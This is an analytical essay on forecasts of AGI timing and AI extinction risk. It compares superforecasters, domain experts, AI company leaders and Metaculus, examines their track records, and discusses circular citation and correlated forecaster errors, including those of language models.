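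Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why the estimates may be too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and some people in AI safety use a high estimate to show commitment to the cause. They add that under Metaculus's scoring rule, the penalty is unlimited if something a forecaster called impossible happens, so an unsure forecaster should give a higher number. This last reason applies poorly to extinction because, as forecasters on Metaculus have joked, nobody loses points if the world ends, so they have an incentive to give a lower number.

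Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters' estimate to the AI experts' if one must be used. They cite earlier research in which trained generalists forecast better than specialists. But they also argue that skill on other questions is no evidence of skill on this one, which removes most of the reason for their preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the tournament's short-term questions, so those results do not support the preference either.

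In a published reply, a product manager at Metaculus who had previously worked at FRI argued that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asked by how much. This is a fair objection, because they cannot know the direction of the effect if the risk is as hard to estimate as they say. She was less fair in writing that they call the risk negligible, since they had said that policies should be helpful "even if the risk is negligible".

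In her main example, one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day, which the first had thought 1 per cent likely and the second 80 per cent likely. The first person moves to one in a thousand, and the second barely moves. The numbers show where the two disagreed, but the first person's are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, times a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The error rather supports her argument, since nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat worrying".

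She also pointed to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021, and the crowd's forecast rose from 34 per cent on 15 December to 70 per cent on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting that there would be no war. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but new evidence about Ukraine arrived every week and the outcome was known within eleven weeks. She hoped that forecasts of AI progress would show over time whose judgement to trust on the larger question. The XPT gives little reason to expect this, because superforecasters and experts agreed on many of the short-term questions but disagreed about extinction.

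The reply shows that numbers help to reveal where people disagree, but not that a government can use one to justify a costly restriction. On that point Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument. It is harder for them to answer the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration, one of whom wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. For anyone who agrees, the difference between 0.38 and 3 per cent may not matter much. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this reasoning because it could justify drastic measures based on a guess.

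People in government also differ over what counts as a high probability. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. That is five times the median extinction forecast of the XPT's AI experts and about 40 times that of its superforecasters.

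## Choosing the track record: AI companies, superforecasters and who was right

People who can't decide which crowd to believe often ask who has been right before. By late 2026 several writers had graded past forecasts about AI, and two reached opposite results. In October 2026 Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Seven weeks earlier, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed one hit among five settled forecasts, and heads of AI companies had made three of the four that missed.

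### What company spokespeople quote

AI companies seem to quote crowd forecasts rarely. The clearest case of one doing so is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which argues that AGI before the end of the decade is plausible. The paper starts from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. In this test, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine passes if it fools at least two judges. The paper cites the Metaculus forecast for Kurzweil's prediction, which had risen from 26 per cent in May 2020 to 80 per cent in late October 2024.

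The researchers called that forecast perhaps the best example of support for short timelines. But they define AGI as a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a machine might pass for a person in conversation without coming close to that standard. The general AI question on the same site, which requires a long Turing test and much else, had a median of January 2032 that December and would have given weaker support for AGI this decade.

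The rest of the passage is more balanced. It includes median forecasts of 2040, 2043 and 2047 for various kinds of advanced AI, and the researchers conclude only that the date is uncertain. They also warn that AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record", citing a study of 95 predictions from before 2015 in which the experts contradicted one another and did not stand out from non-experts. In a footnote, they treat financial markets as a useful but noisy indicator, and cite the roughly thirtyfold growth of the chipmaker Nvidia in five years as a sign of what investors expect.

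Anthropic's spokespeople mostly cite the company's own forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The date came from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, put the chance of this at about 6 per cent, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same date to Politico. The blogger Willison (2025) wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously because of his newsletter.

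In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave a chance of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he also gave 30 per cent by 2027. Clark relied mainly on test scores and on measurements by METR and Anthropic. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and Clark says a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. He also cited an individual forecaster, Ajeya Cotra of METR, but his case did not depend on her. A measurement is easier to examine than a crowd's opinion, although Anthropic chose this task and reported the result itself.

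Clark has also reported a crowd forecast that doesn't suit his company. His *Import AI 452* (2026) covered a puzzle in forecasts of economic growth from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). According to daily.dev's summary of the issue, economists, AI experts and forecasters expected AI to keep improving but to add only about one percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, in sharp contrast to the labs' predictions. FRI's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* adds that the economists saw a 14 per cent chance of exceptionally rapid progress, which they thought could raise growth considerably.

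In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the market commentator Klement used the same survey against the companies. He wrote that if readers ignore "AI boosters" such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, there is wide agreement that the economic effect will be moderate at best. He attributed part of the AI experts' optimism to self-interest. He may be right, but discounting their views makes agreement easier to find, because the industry specialists, only 27 of the survey's 560 participants, were the group most likely to disagree.

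### Todd's list: test scores and revenue

Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He also writes a newsletter about AGI and has been a member of LEAP, FRI's expert panel, since August 2025, so he was grading himself along with the others. These are the main items he scored:

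| What Todd scored | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
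| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% by December 2027 | Apparently in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

The forecasts in the first two rows are Todd's own, and he writes that they were higher than most other people's. Both his forecasts and the panel's are as he reports them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* supports one of the outcomes, giving a FrontierMath score of 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025, which agrees with his figure of 40.

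Epoch AI's article also complicates his conclusion with results from a separate survey. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right. The same respondents were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They too underestimated progress, but Epoch AI thought that most of their forecasts looked pretty good. Todd's panel forecast of 32 per cent was for a year later, so on FrontierMath the survey respondents were right as a group, while an unusually optimistic member of the panel was far too low.

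Most of Todd's items are quantities that rise as AI improves. Someone who underestimates the general pace will forecast too low on nearly all of them, so six misses may come from a single mistake. Todd gives roughly this explanation himself. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

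A list made up mainly of economic forecasts would have given a milder result, and could have supported an article about how well the same people had done. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that they were right. He also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in total revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

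Todd says that anyone who took company leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done pretty well. That is a wide margin. Taking three times as long as predicted is a small error on a six-month forecast, but it would be a large one on a forecast for several years. When Anthropic gave the White House its date for powerful AI, that date was about 21 months away. With the same margin, powerful AI could arrive at any time from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2030. Todd's evidence covers much shorter periods than that.

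He also rates the scenario *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. The scenario's own team calculated that figure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario underestimated revenue growth, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### The ledger's list: bold claims with early deadlines

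No author or operator signs the AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard, so readers can't judge that person's stake. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check verdicts without seeing the site's own. Grok comes from Elon Musk's AI company, although his forecast is among the misses. The issue of 4 September 2026 had five settled forecasts:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them (missed).
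- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 (missed).
- Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (missed).
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (missed).
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could kill everyone, bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (hit).

Six other forecasts were still open, including Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI was a decade away, Demis Hassabis's prediction of AGI in five to ten years, and a forecast about the arrival of weakly general AI. Open forecasts don't count towards the score, so a cautious person who gives a distant date can't yet be marked wrong, while someone who predicts next year soon can be.

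The site collects "the loudest public predictions", and bold predictions are more likely to be loud. All four misses gave too early a date. Forecasts can also underestimate AI, as Todd's list shows, but none of the ledger's settled forecasts did. Five forecasts is also a very small sample. If each had had an even chance of coming true, there would have been about a 19 per cent chance of one hit or none.

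Some of the verdicts depend on how the site reads the claim. It grades Hinton on the number of American radiologists, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase shows that it would have been bad advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether software now reads scans better than they do. The entry's most prominent figure, a 25.7 per cent growth in the supply of radiologists between 2023 and 2055, is itself a forecast.

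Other scorers agree that Amodei was wrong about code. In March 2025 he said AI would write 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took him to mean code at Anthropic, which made the forecast easier to meet, and still judged that it had not come true. *2025 in AI predictions* marked it false "in the relevant sense" and argued that the number of lines written is a poor measure. Similarly, Redwood Research's other article said that AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's staff committed by late 2025, yet the staff said it made them only 20 to 40 per cent faster.

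On a scorecard of hits and misses, a forecast that is off by a few months counts the same as one that is off by decades. Todd measured how late the companies' predictions came true, so he could describe their leaders as slightly too optimistic even though their predictions count as misses on the scorecard. The two results are compatible. Company leaders often named dates that were too early, while the crowds Todd examined expected too little progress.

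The critics' record also depends on which list of predictions is used. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correct for predicting that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025. Marcus does badly on Todd's list because he dismissed as "pure fantasy" a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that anticipated AI's recent successes in mathematics. An older article, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and found that in the broadest summary they had been "just right".

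### Thirty-eight questions from the XPT

The XPT offers a better test than either list, because FRI wrote its questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. By mid-2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported, 38 of them had resolved. The full set was 172. The resolved questions covered AI tests, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to what happened in AI:

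| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The olympiad medal, the only correct prediction in the ledger, surprised them most. A reader who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress could use these odds to decide how far to shift towards the experts. The medal alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but that is much too strong, because all four surprises came largely from language models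 improving faster than people expected.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Enthusiasm for their own fields would explain both the experts' better AI forecasts and their worse climate ones. However, the experts in the two fields were mostly different people, and two climate questions are weak evidence.

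Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. A speaker can therefore truthfully say that experts gave the AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, or that superforecasters did as well as experts, which describes the whole tournament and not just AI.

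Neither group's record is impressive. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did only about as well as assuming the trend would continue.

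A platform's general reputation can also mislead readers about its AI forecasts. Earlier studies described by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus's forecasts on AI questions were significantly better than chance but less accurate than the average for all questions on the site.

### From test scores to extinction, and from missed deadlines to 2050

FRI found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. Risk advocates could argue that superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, so their 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 must be too low, but this result doesn't support that inference. The evidence is weak, since participants differed little in skill and 38 questions measure it only roughly, so the study could easily have missed a real link. Still, it gives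 no support to anyone who says that the best forecasters share their view of the danger.

The advocates' argument still has some merit. The superforecasters' low figure depended partly on their late date for AGI, and the test results suggest that they expected progress to be too slow. But even when they assumed AGI by 2070, their figure rose only to 1 per cent. It might be higher if they assumed AGI in 2030, which would leave more time for a catastrophe this century. The larger disagreement is about what very capable systems would do, and mathematics scores provide little evidence about that.

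The opposite argument is based on the companies' failures. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* ("Unshaken pessimists predict doom") that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Krishnan's argument has the same weakness as Sacks's post, because Anthropic's date was still more than a year away. The weak reception of one company's model was at most a reason to expect AGI somewhat later.

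A reader commenting under *The case for AGI by 2030* made a more careful version of this argument. The reader wrote that it is the job of company heads to overhype, and that nobody relies on crypto executives for the future of crypto. The comment recommends relying instead on outside experts and superforecasters, who tend to give much later dates. Company heads do have an incentive to overhype, and the misses in the ledger fit that incentive. But this is not a reason to trust later dates, and the superforecasters erred in the other direction on the AI questions in the XPT.

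LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI, which assumes that AGI arrives this century, has to be judged on its own evidence. Todd's results are some evidence that the date is too late, because people who underestimate test scores and revenue may also overestimate how long AI will take to do whole jobs. That evidence is limited because LEAP's definition of AGI includes every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasts about GDP and employment are closer to that definition, and they have held up so far.

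A deadline that passes without AGI is also weaker evidence than it seems. One XPT question is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

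## When a community cites its own forecasts as outside confirmation

Track records can't yet show which crowd to trust about AGI, so people often look for agreement between sources instead. A date seems more reliable when a forecasting platform, a research group and a careers organisation all give roughly the same one. Their agreement is extra evidence only if they reached their dates independently.

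Critics worry about a loop in which a community's arguments influence the forecasts it later cites as outside confirmation. It starts when people who work on AI risk publish arguments that AGI is near or dangerous. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Some readers of these arguments then forecast AGI on a platform such as Metaculus, and organisations close to the movement cite the platform's median as what "forecasters" expect. People who read the citation find the original arguments more credible. Some of them start forecasting too, and the next median includes their answers.

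Forecasters ought to read long reports and organisations ought to cite forecasts, so each step can be reasonable. The citation becomes circular when a speaker presents the forecast as independent support for a view that the forecasters already shared and drew on. A speaker avoids this error by disclosing the overlap, for example by adding that "many of these forecasters have read the same reports as we have".

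Samotsvety (2022) describes a small version of the loop. The forecasting group discussed Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* over several weekly meetings. One founder had expected "tons of skepticism", but almost every member seemed to give at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would disempower humanity by 2070. He says this partly changed his own view. Their agreement was some evidence, because skilled forecasters could have read the report and rejected it, but it would have been stronger evidence if they had reached similar numbers without reading it.

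### How many independent opinions a crowd holds

A crowd's average is usually better than a typical member's forecast because some people guess too high and others too low, and their errors cancel. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. Suppose that N forecasters are equally accurate and that any two of them have errors with correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average (its typical squared error) is then (1 + (N − 1)r) / N times the variance of one forecaster. For M independent forecasters it would be 1/M times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the crowd is worth:

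M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation, r, between the errors of human forecasters. If r is 0.3, the 1,900 people who have answered the general AI question on Metaculus are equivalent to 1,900 / (1 + 1,899 × 0.3), or about 3.3 independent forecasters. If r is 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten. Adding more people barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/r.

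If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 experts on FRI's LEAP panel are equivalent to 3.3 independent forecasters, as are the 1,900 on Metaculus. The panel's 60 superforecasters are equivalent to 3.2. Metaculus's larger crowd is therefore a poor reason to prefer it. Adding a second crowd whose errors are unrelated to the first's would double the total to 6.6, which no number of new Metaculus users could do.

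The calculation is only a rough guide, because it describes an average, whereas Metaculus publishes a median, and nobody can measure r for the general AI question until it resolves. The correlation could be higher there than on ordinary questions, because forecasters rely on a few well-known arguments and no results have yet shown which arguments were wrong. Forecasters can also agree without raising r, which measures the correlation between their errors. For example, ten people who read the same accurate railway timetable will all give the correct departure time. Shared sources make a crowd's forecast worse only where the sources are mistaken, and those mistakes could make AGI seem too near or too far away.

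### Counting the same evidence twice

Readers make a related error when they treat a repeated forecast as a new one. Suppose an official starts with a 10 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees that the crowd on a forecasting platform expects it by 2030, and judges that the crowd would be four times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. By Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds by four, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 31 per cent.

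Next she reads a research group's report that gives the same date. If she multiplies by four again, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. Another such report, counted the same way, would take her to 88 per cent. But if the group copied the platform's date, its report would look the same whether or not AGI was coming by 2030. The right multiplier would then be one, and she should stay at 31 per cent. If the group did some work of its own, the multiplier might be 1.5, which would bring her to 40 per cent.

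Forecasters can make a similar mistake with one another's numbers. In a deference cascade, people move their forecasts towards those already published, and later forecasters then move towards the adjusted numbers. Suppose four forecasters publish in turn. The first expects AGI in 2030, and the other three would each say 2050 from their own reasoning. Each of these three publishes the midpoint between her own date and the average of the earlier published ones. The published dates are 2030, 2040, mid-2042 and late 2043, which average about 2039. Without deference, the average would have been 2045. The first forecaster's date has more than half the weight in the final average only because she published first. A reader would see three forecasts in the early 2040s, although none of the three forecasters would have chosen those years alone.

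Cascades can also make AGI seem further away. One forum user who gives short timelines said that deferring to others made his median date somewhat later, so he usually publishes a number based more on his own reasoning. But he finds it hard to separate that reasoning from the deference.

### Who the forecasters are

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the forecasting community has "a strong overlap with effective altruism". They argue that people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting, so the group as a whole leans towards worry. They do not accuse individual forecasters of bias, and they give no figures for the overlap, which probably differs a lot between crowds.

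Some of the clearest numbers come from the XPT. According to figures a forum user quoted from its report, 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup is a weak sign of belief, and the 42 per cent covers experts in every field, not only AI. Even so, the figures mean that a risk advocate has a weaker case for citing the XPT experts as outsiders than a critic has for citing the superforecasters. They also count against applying Narayanan and Kapoor's claim to superforecasters in general.

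Samotsvety is closer to their description. The group recruited most of its members for their accuracy but added some through social connections, which its post says made it "a bit more EA-skewed". Six of the 11 people who forecast AI risk in 2022 had been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. The post also reports separate results for the other five, as a check for bias within the group. They put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 14 per cent, against 25 per cent for the whole group, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 at 23 per cent, against 38 per cent.

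The two sets of results were much closer on timing. The five gave AGI a 26 per cent chance within 20 years, against 32 per cent for the whole group, and a 77 per cent chance by 2100, against 73 per cent. Involvement in the movement therefore seems to go with a higher estimate of danger much more than with an earlier date for AGI. The evidence is thin, because Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest, which left three answers out of five. The five were not really outsiders either, since most of the group had read at least part of Carlsmith's report and several of the five had become more involved in the movement since joining.

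The evidence is worst for Metaculus, the crowd that people quote most. A Metaculus staff member who posts as "christian" invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to take the platform's first user survey in nearly three years and promised to share the findings. Metaculus does not seem to have published how many of its forecasters belong to the effective altruism movement. A survey that recruits on that forum would probably overstate the number.

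Donations are an indirect sign of forecasters' sympathies. Metaculus reports that its users gave $21,966.07 of their prize winnings to funds and organisations aligned with effective altruism between January 2023 and August 2025. That is less than $700 a month, and without the total prize money nobody can tell whether it is a large share. The ten charities that received the most include two that work on long-term risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and several that work on global health and animal welfare. The donations show that some forecasters sympathise with the movement, but they are weak evidence about the 1,900 people who forecast general AI.

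Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a study, led by Shazeda Ahmed, of how people in AI safety form their beliefs. They quote its description of "cohesive, interwoven social structures of knowledge-production and community-building", and say it helps explain why forecasting became so important to the community, whereas most scientists rely on practices such as peer review. A tightly connected community could easily repeat its own conclusions, but a description of its culture does not show how many of its members forecast on a platform or how much their forecasts shift the median.

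### Five forecasts in one review

A literature review published by the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2023 shows how hard it is to count independent sources. Part of it combined five judgement-based forecasts, using the average of the weights that eight staff members gave each one for trustworthiness. The review's table uses Epoch AI's own versions of the forecasts, some of which it had to estimate from only a few published numbers.

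| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median | Connection with other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 | Members chosen partly for their results on Metaculus |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 | 314 forecasters, who could read all the others |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 | Based on her own model, which the review also lists separately |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 | Drew on several published models |
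| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 | 738 researchers, 17% of those invited |

The combined median was 2045, with a 57 per cent chance by 2050. Samotsvety and Metaculus made up 63 per cent of the weight and were closely connected. Samotsvety (2023) based its definition of AGI on a Metaculus question and said that "our colleagues at Epoch" had requested the new forecast for this review. Misha Yagudin, one of the group's founders, commented on the review before publication. The group was also connected to the next source, since the founder who wrote the 2022 post ranked Cotra among the few people whose AI risk forecasts he trusted more than Samotsvety's.

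Because the weights are unequal, the five forecasts would count as only about 3.8 sources even if they were completely independent (one divided by the sum of the squared weights, about 0.263). If each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.3, the count would fall to 2.1, and at 0.5 it would fall to 1.6. The true correlation is unknown, but two seems a fairer count than five because the first four forecasts come from people who read one another's work, and only the survey comes from a clearly different group.

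If we treat the first four as a single source and give the survey as much weight as all of them together, the chance by 2050 falls from 57 to 49 per cent under the method Epoch AI used. That is a smaller change than the word "circular" might suggest. Averaging connected forecasts gives one group's opinion too much weight, but unlike multiplying the odds twice, it doesn't push the result beyond what that group believes. The greater danger is that readers will see five rows with similar dates and become too confident. The survey shouldn't get half the weight either, because people who expect AGI soon may have been more willing to answer it.

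The review notes that the forecasts define AI milestones differently and that its authors do not necessarily endorse the conclusions, and it includes every staff member's weights. It does not claim that the forecasts are independent. When Sevilla (2023) announced the review on a forum in *Literature review of TAI timelines*, one reader wished it were "easier to tell how independent these different approaches/models are". Sevilla thanked her for the feedback. Another reader saw a severe echo chamber and gave more weight to a model based on the history of research, which put only an 11 per cent chance on transformative AI by 2050. A third asked about financial markets, which might have been a more independent source. Sevilla replied that a brief search had found no market analysis that was easy to turn into numbers.

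Future Matters' *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in* later added another step to this circular citation. It called the review the best existing summary of what people knew about AI timelines, and reported Samotsvety's new forecast alongside it. Readers could easily have taken these as two findings that supported each other, although Samotsvety's forecast makes up the largest part of the review's combined forecast.

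In a forum discussion about whether to ignore Metaculus's AI forecasts, one user cited its weight of 0.23 in Epoch AI's review as a reason not to. That weight largely reflected existing trust. Epoch AI explains that most of its staff knew Metaculus and Samotsvety and had relatively high trust in their forecasting ability. The same discussion also included evidence that did not depend on trust. On 21 AI questions, the Metaculus community's forecasts from six months before resolution had an average Brier score of 0.240, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent every time (lower is better). This evidence supports Metaculus much less than the weight does.

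### Evidence against a simple echo

If forecasters only copied what they saw, their answers should become more alike as more people forecast on a question. A forum analysis of 626 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had lasted less than a year found little sign of such herding. The middle half of the answers covered 22 percentage points on average with four forecasters, and still covered 21 points with 32 forecasters. The crowd's forecast also kept moving as people joined, and one move did not predict the direction of the next. A commenter found a small exception, in that people entered the median itself more often than their preference for multiples of five would explain.

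This is good evidence against the idea that forecasters copied the number on the page, but much weaker evidence against shared reading, because people who arrive with the same ideas don't need to copy. In the same data, accuracy improved only slowly after about ten forecasters. The formula predicts this pattern at a correlation of 0.3, where ten forecasters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and an unlimited number to only 3.3. But easy questions could produce the same pattern, and none of the questions had the long wait that makes AGI forecasts so hard to correct.

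Groups with many of the same influences have also disagreed sharply. Samotsvety's estimate of AI risk was about ten times that of Metaculus, and differing definitions probably explain only part of the gap. Within Samotsvety, takeover estimates ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent, whereas members would have given similar answers if they had simply repeated the group's best-known report. The dates agree more closely, but the earlier comparison found that involvement in effective altruism made little difference to Samotsvety's dates. A common response to the same news about AI is therefore at least as likely an explanation as loyalty to a movement.

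Superforecasters are harder to explain for anyone who thinks that exposure to the arguments is enough to change people's minds. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares their 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists with Samotsvety's 31 per cent chance of AGI by then. The questions differ, but both groups had spent time on the arguments. The sceptics in FRI's later project also hardly changed their estimates.

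A reader of Astral Codex Ten attributed that result mostly to how FRI had selected the two groups. That is a fair objection to using the project as a test of persuasion in general. It also suggests how a loop could work without changing many minds. Suppose a report convinces one reader in five, and those readers go on to forecast AI while the rest lose interest. The crowd on AI questions would then largely agree with the report, although it had failed to convince most of its readers. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who takes up forecasting concerns this kind of selection, and neither the herding analysis nor the superforecasters who kept their views are evidence against it.

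The evidence doesn't support the claim that Metaculus merely repeats what effective altruists believe, but it gives good reason to doubt that Metaculus, Samotsvety and the reports they read are independent of one another. An effective altruist organisation can cite them as considered opinions from people who know the arguments, but should not present them as an outside check on those arguments.

### Critics, investors and companies

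Critics also cite work by people close to them. Narayanan and Kapoor support their account of the AI safety community with the study led by Ahmed, whom they describe as a colleague at Princeton. She also commented on the paper their essay draws on. They disclose both facts, so readers can take them into account, but the study is not outside confirmation of their view.

Low estimates can circulate just as high ones do. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the published XPT medians may influence any future tournament that rewards people for predicting one another's answers, as the XPT did for distant events. Participants would have a reason to start from the old median and adjust it slightly. The warning appears in a discussion of why estimates of AI risk may be too high, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. If a second tournament produced a similar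 number, a critic who called it fresh confirmation might be counting the first tournament twice. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof, but that is a view about policy and doesn't make the low estimates more independent.

Investors and companies share information too. Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety treated the rise in Nvidia's share price as a noisy sign of what investors expect from AI. But Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which buy them because they expect their systems to improve. An AI company that cites the share price is partly citing its own industry's expectations, although investors also bet their own money on whether the spending will pay off. The bond study by Andrews and Farboodi was more directly connected to crowd forecasts, since it used Metaculus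 to sort the model releases.

A loop between companies and forecasters is plausible but harder to document. According to Wiblin, people began to expect AGI sooner in early 2025 partly because company heads announced short timelines. But the Metaculus forecast cited in DeepMind's paper dates from October 2024, before most of those announcements. To show a complete loop, someone would have to find a company whose own predictions moved the forecast and which then cited the new number as outside support.

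### Forecasters who ask the same language models

Forecasters who have never met can now make similar errors because they consult the same AI systems. Spiro gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). The models might have seen some of the answers in training, so he repeated the test without the 154 questions where this seemed most likely, and the correlation was 0.78.

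All three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points. If this bias extends to questions such as "Will AGI arrive by 2030?", people who consult several models for a second opinion would still tend to get dates that are too early. The study did not test this. It also used models that were old by late 2026, and newer ones may make different errors. The results are still a reason for caution about the AI Forecast Ledger, which relies on two AI models to check its verdicts, because agreement between them may be little stronger evidence than one model's answer.

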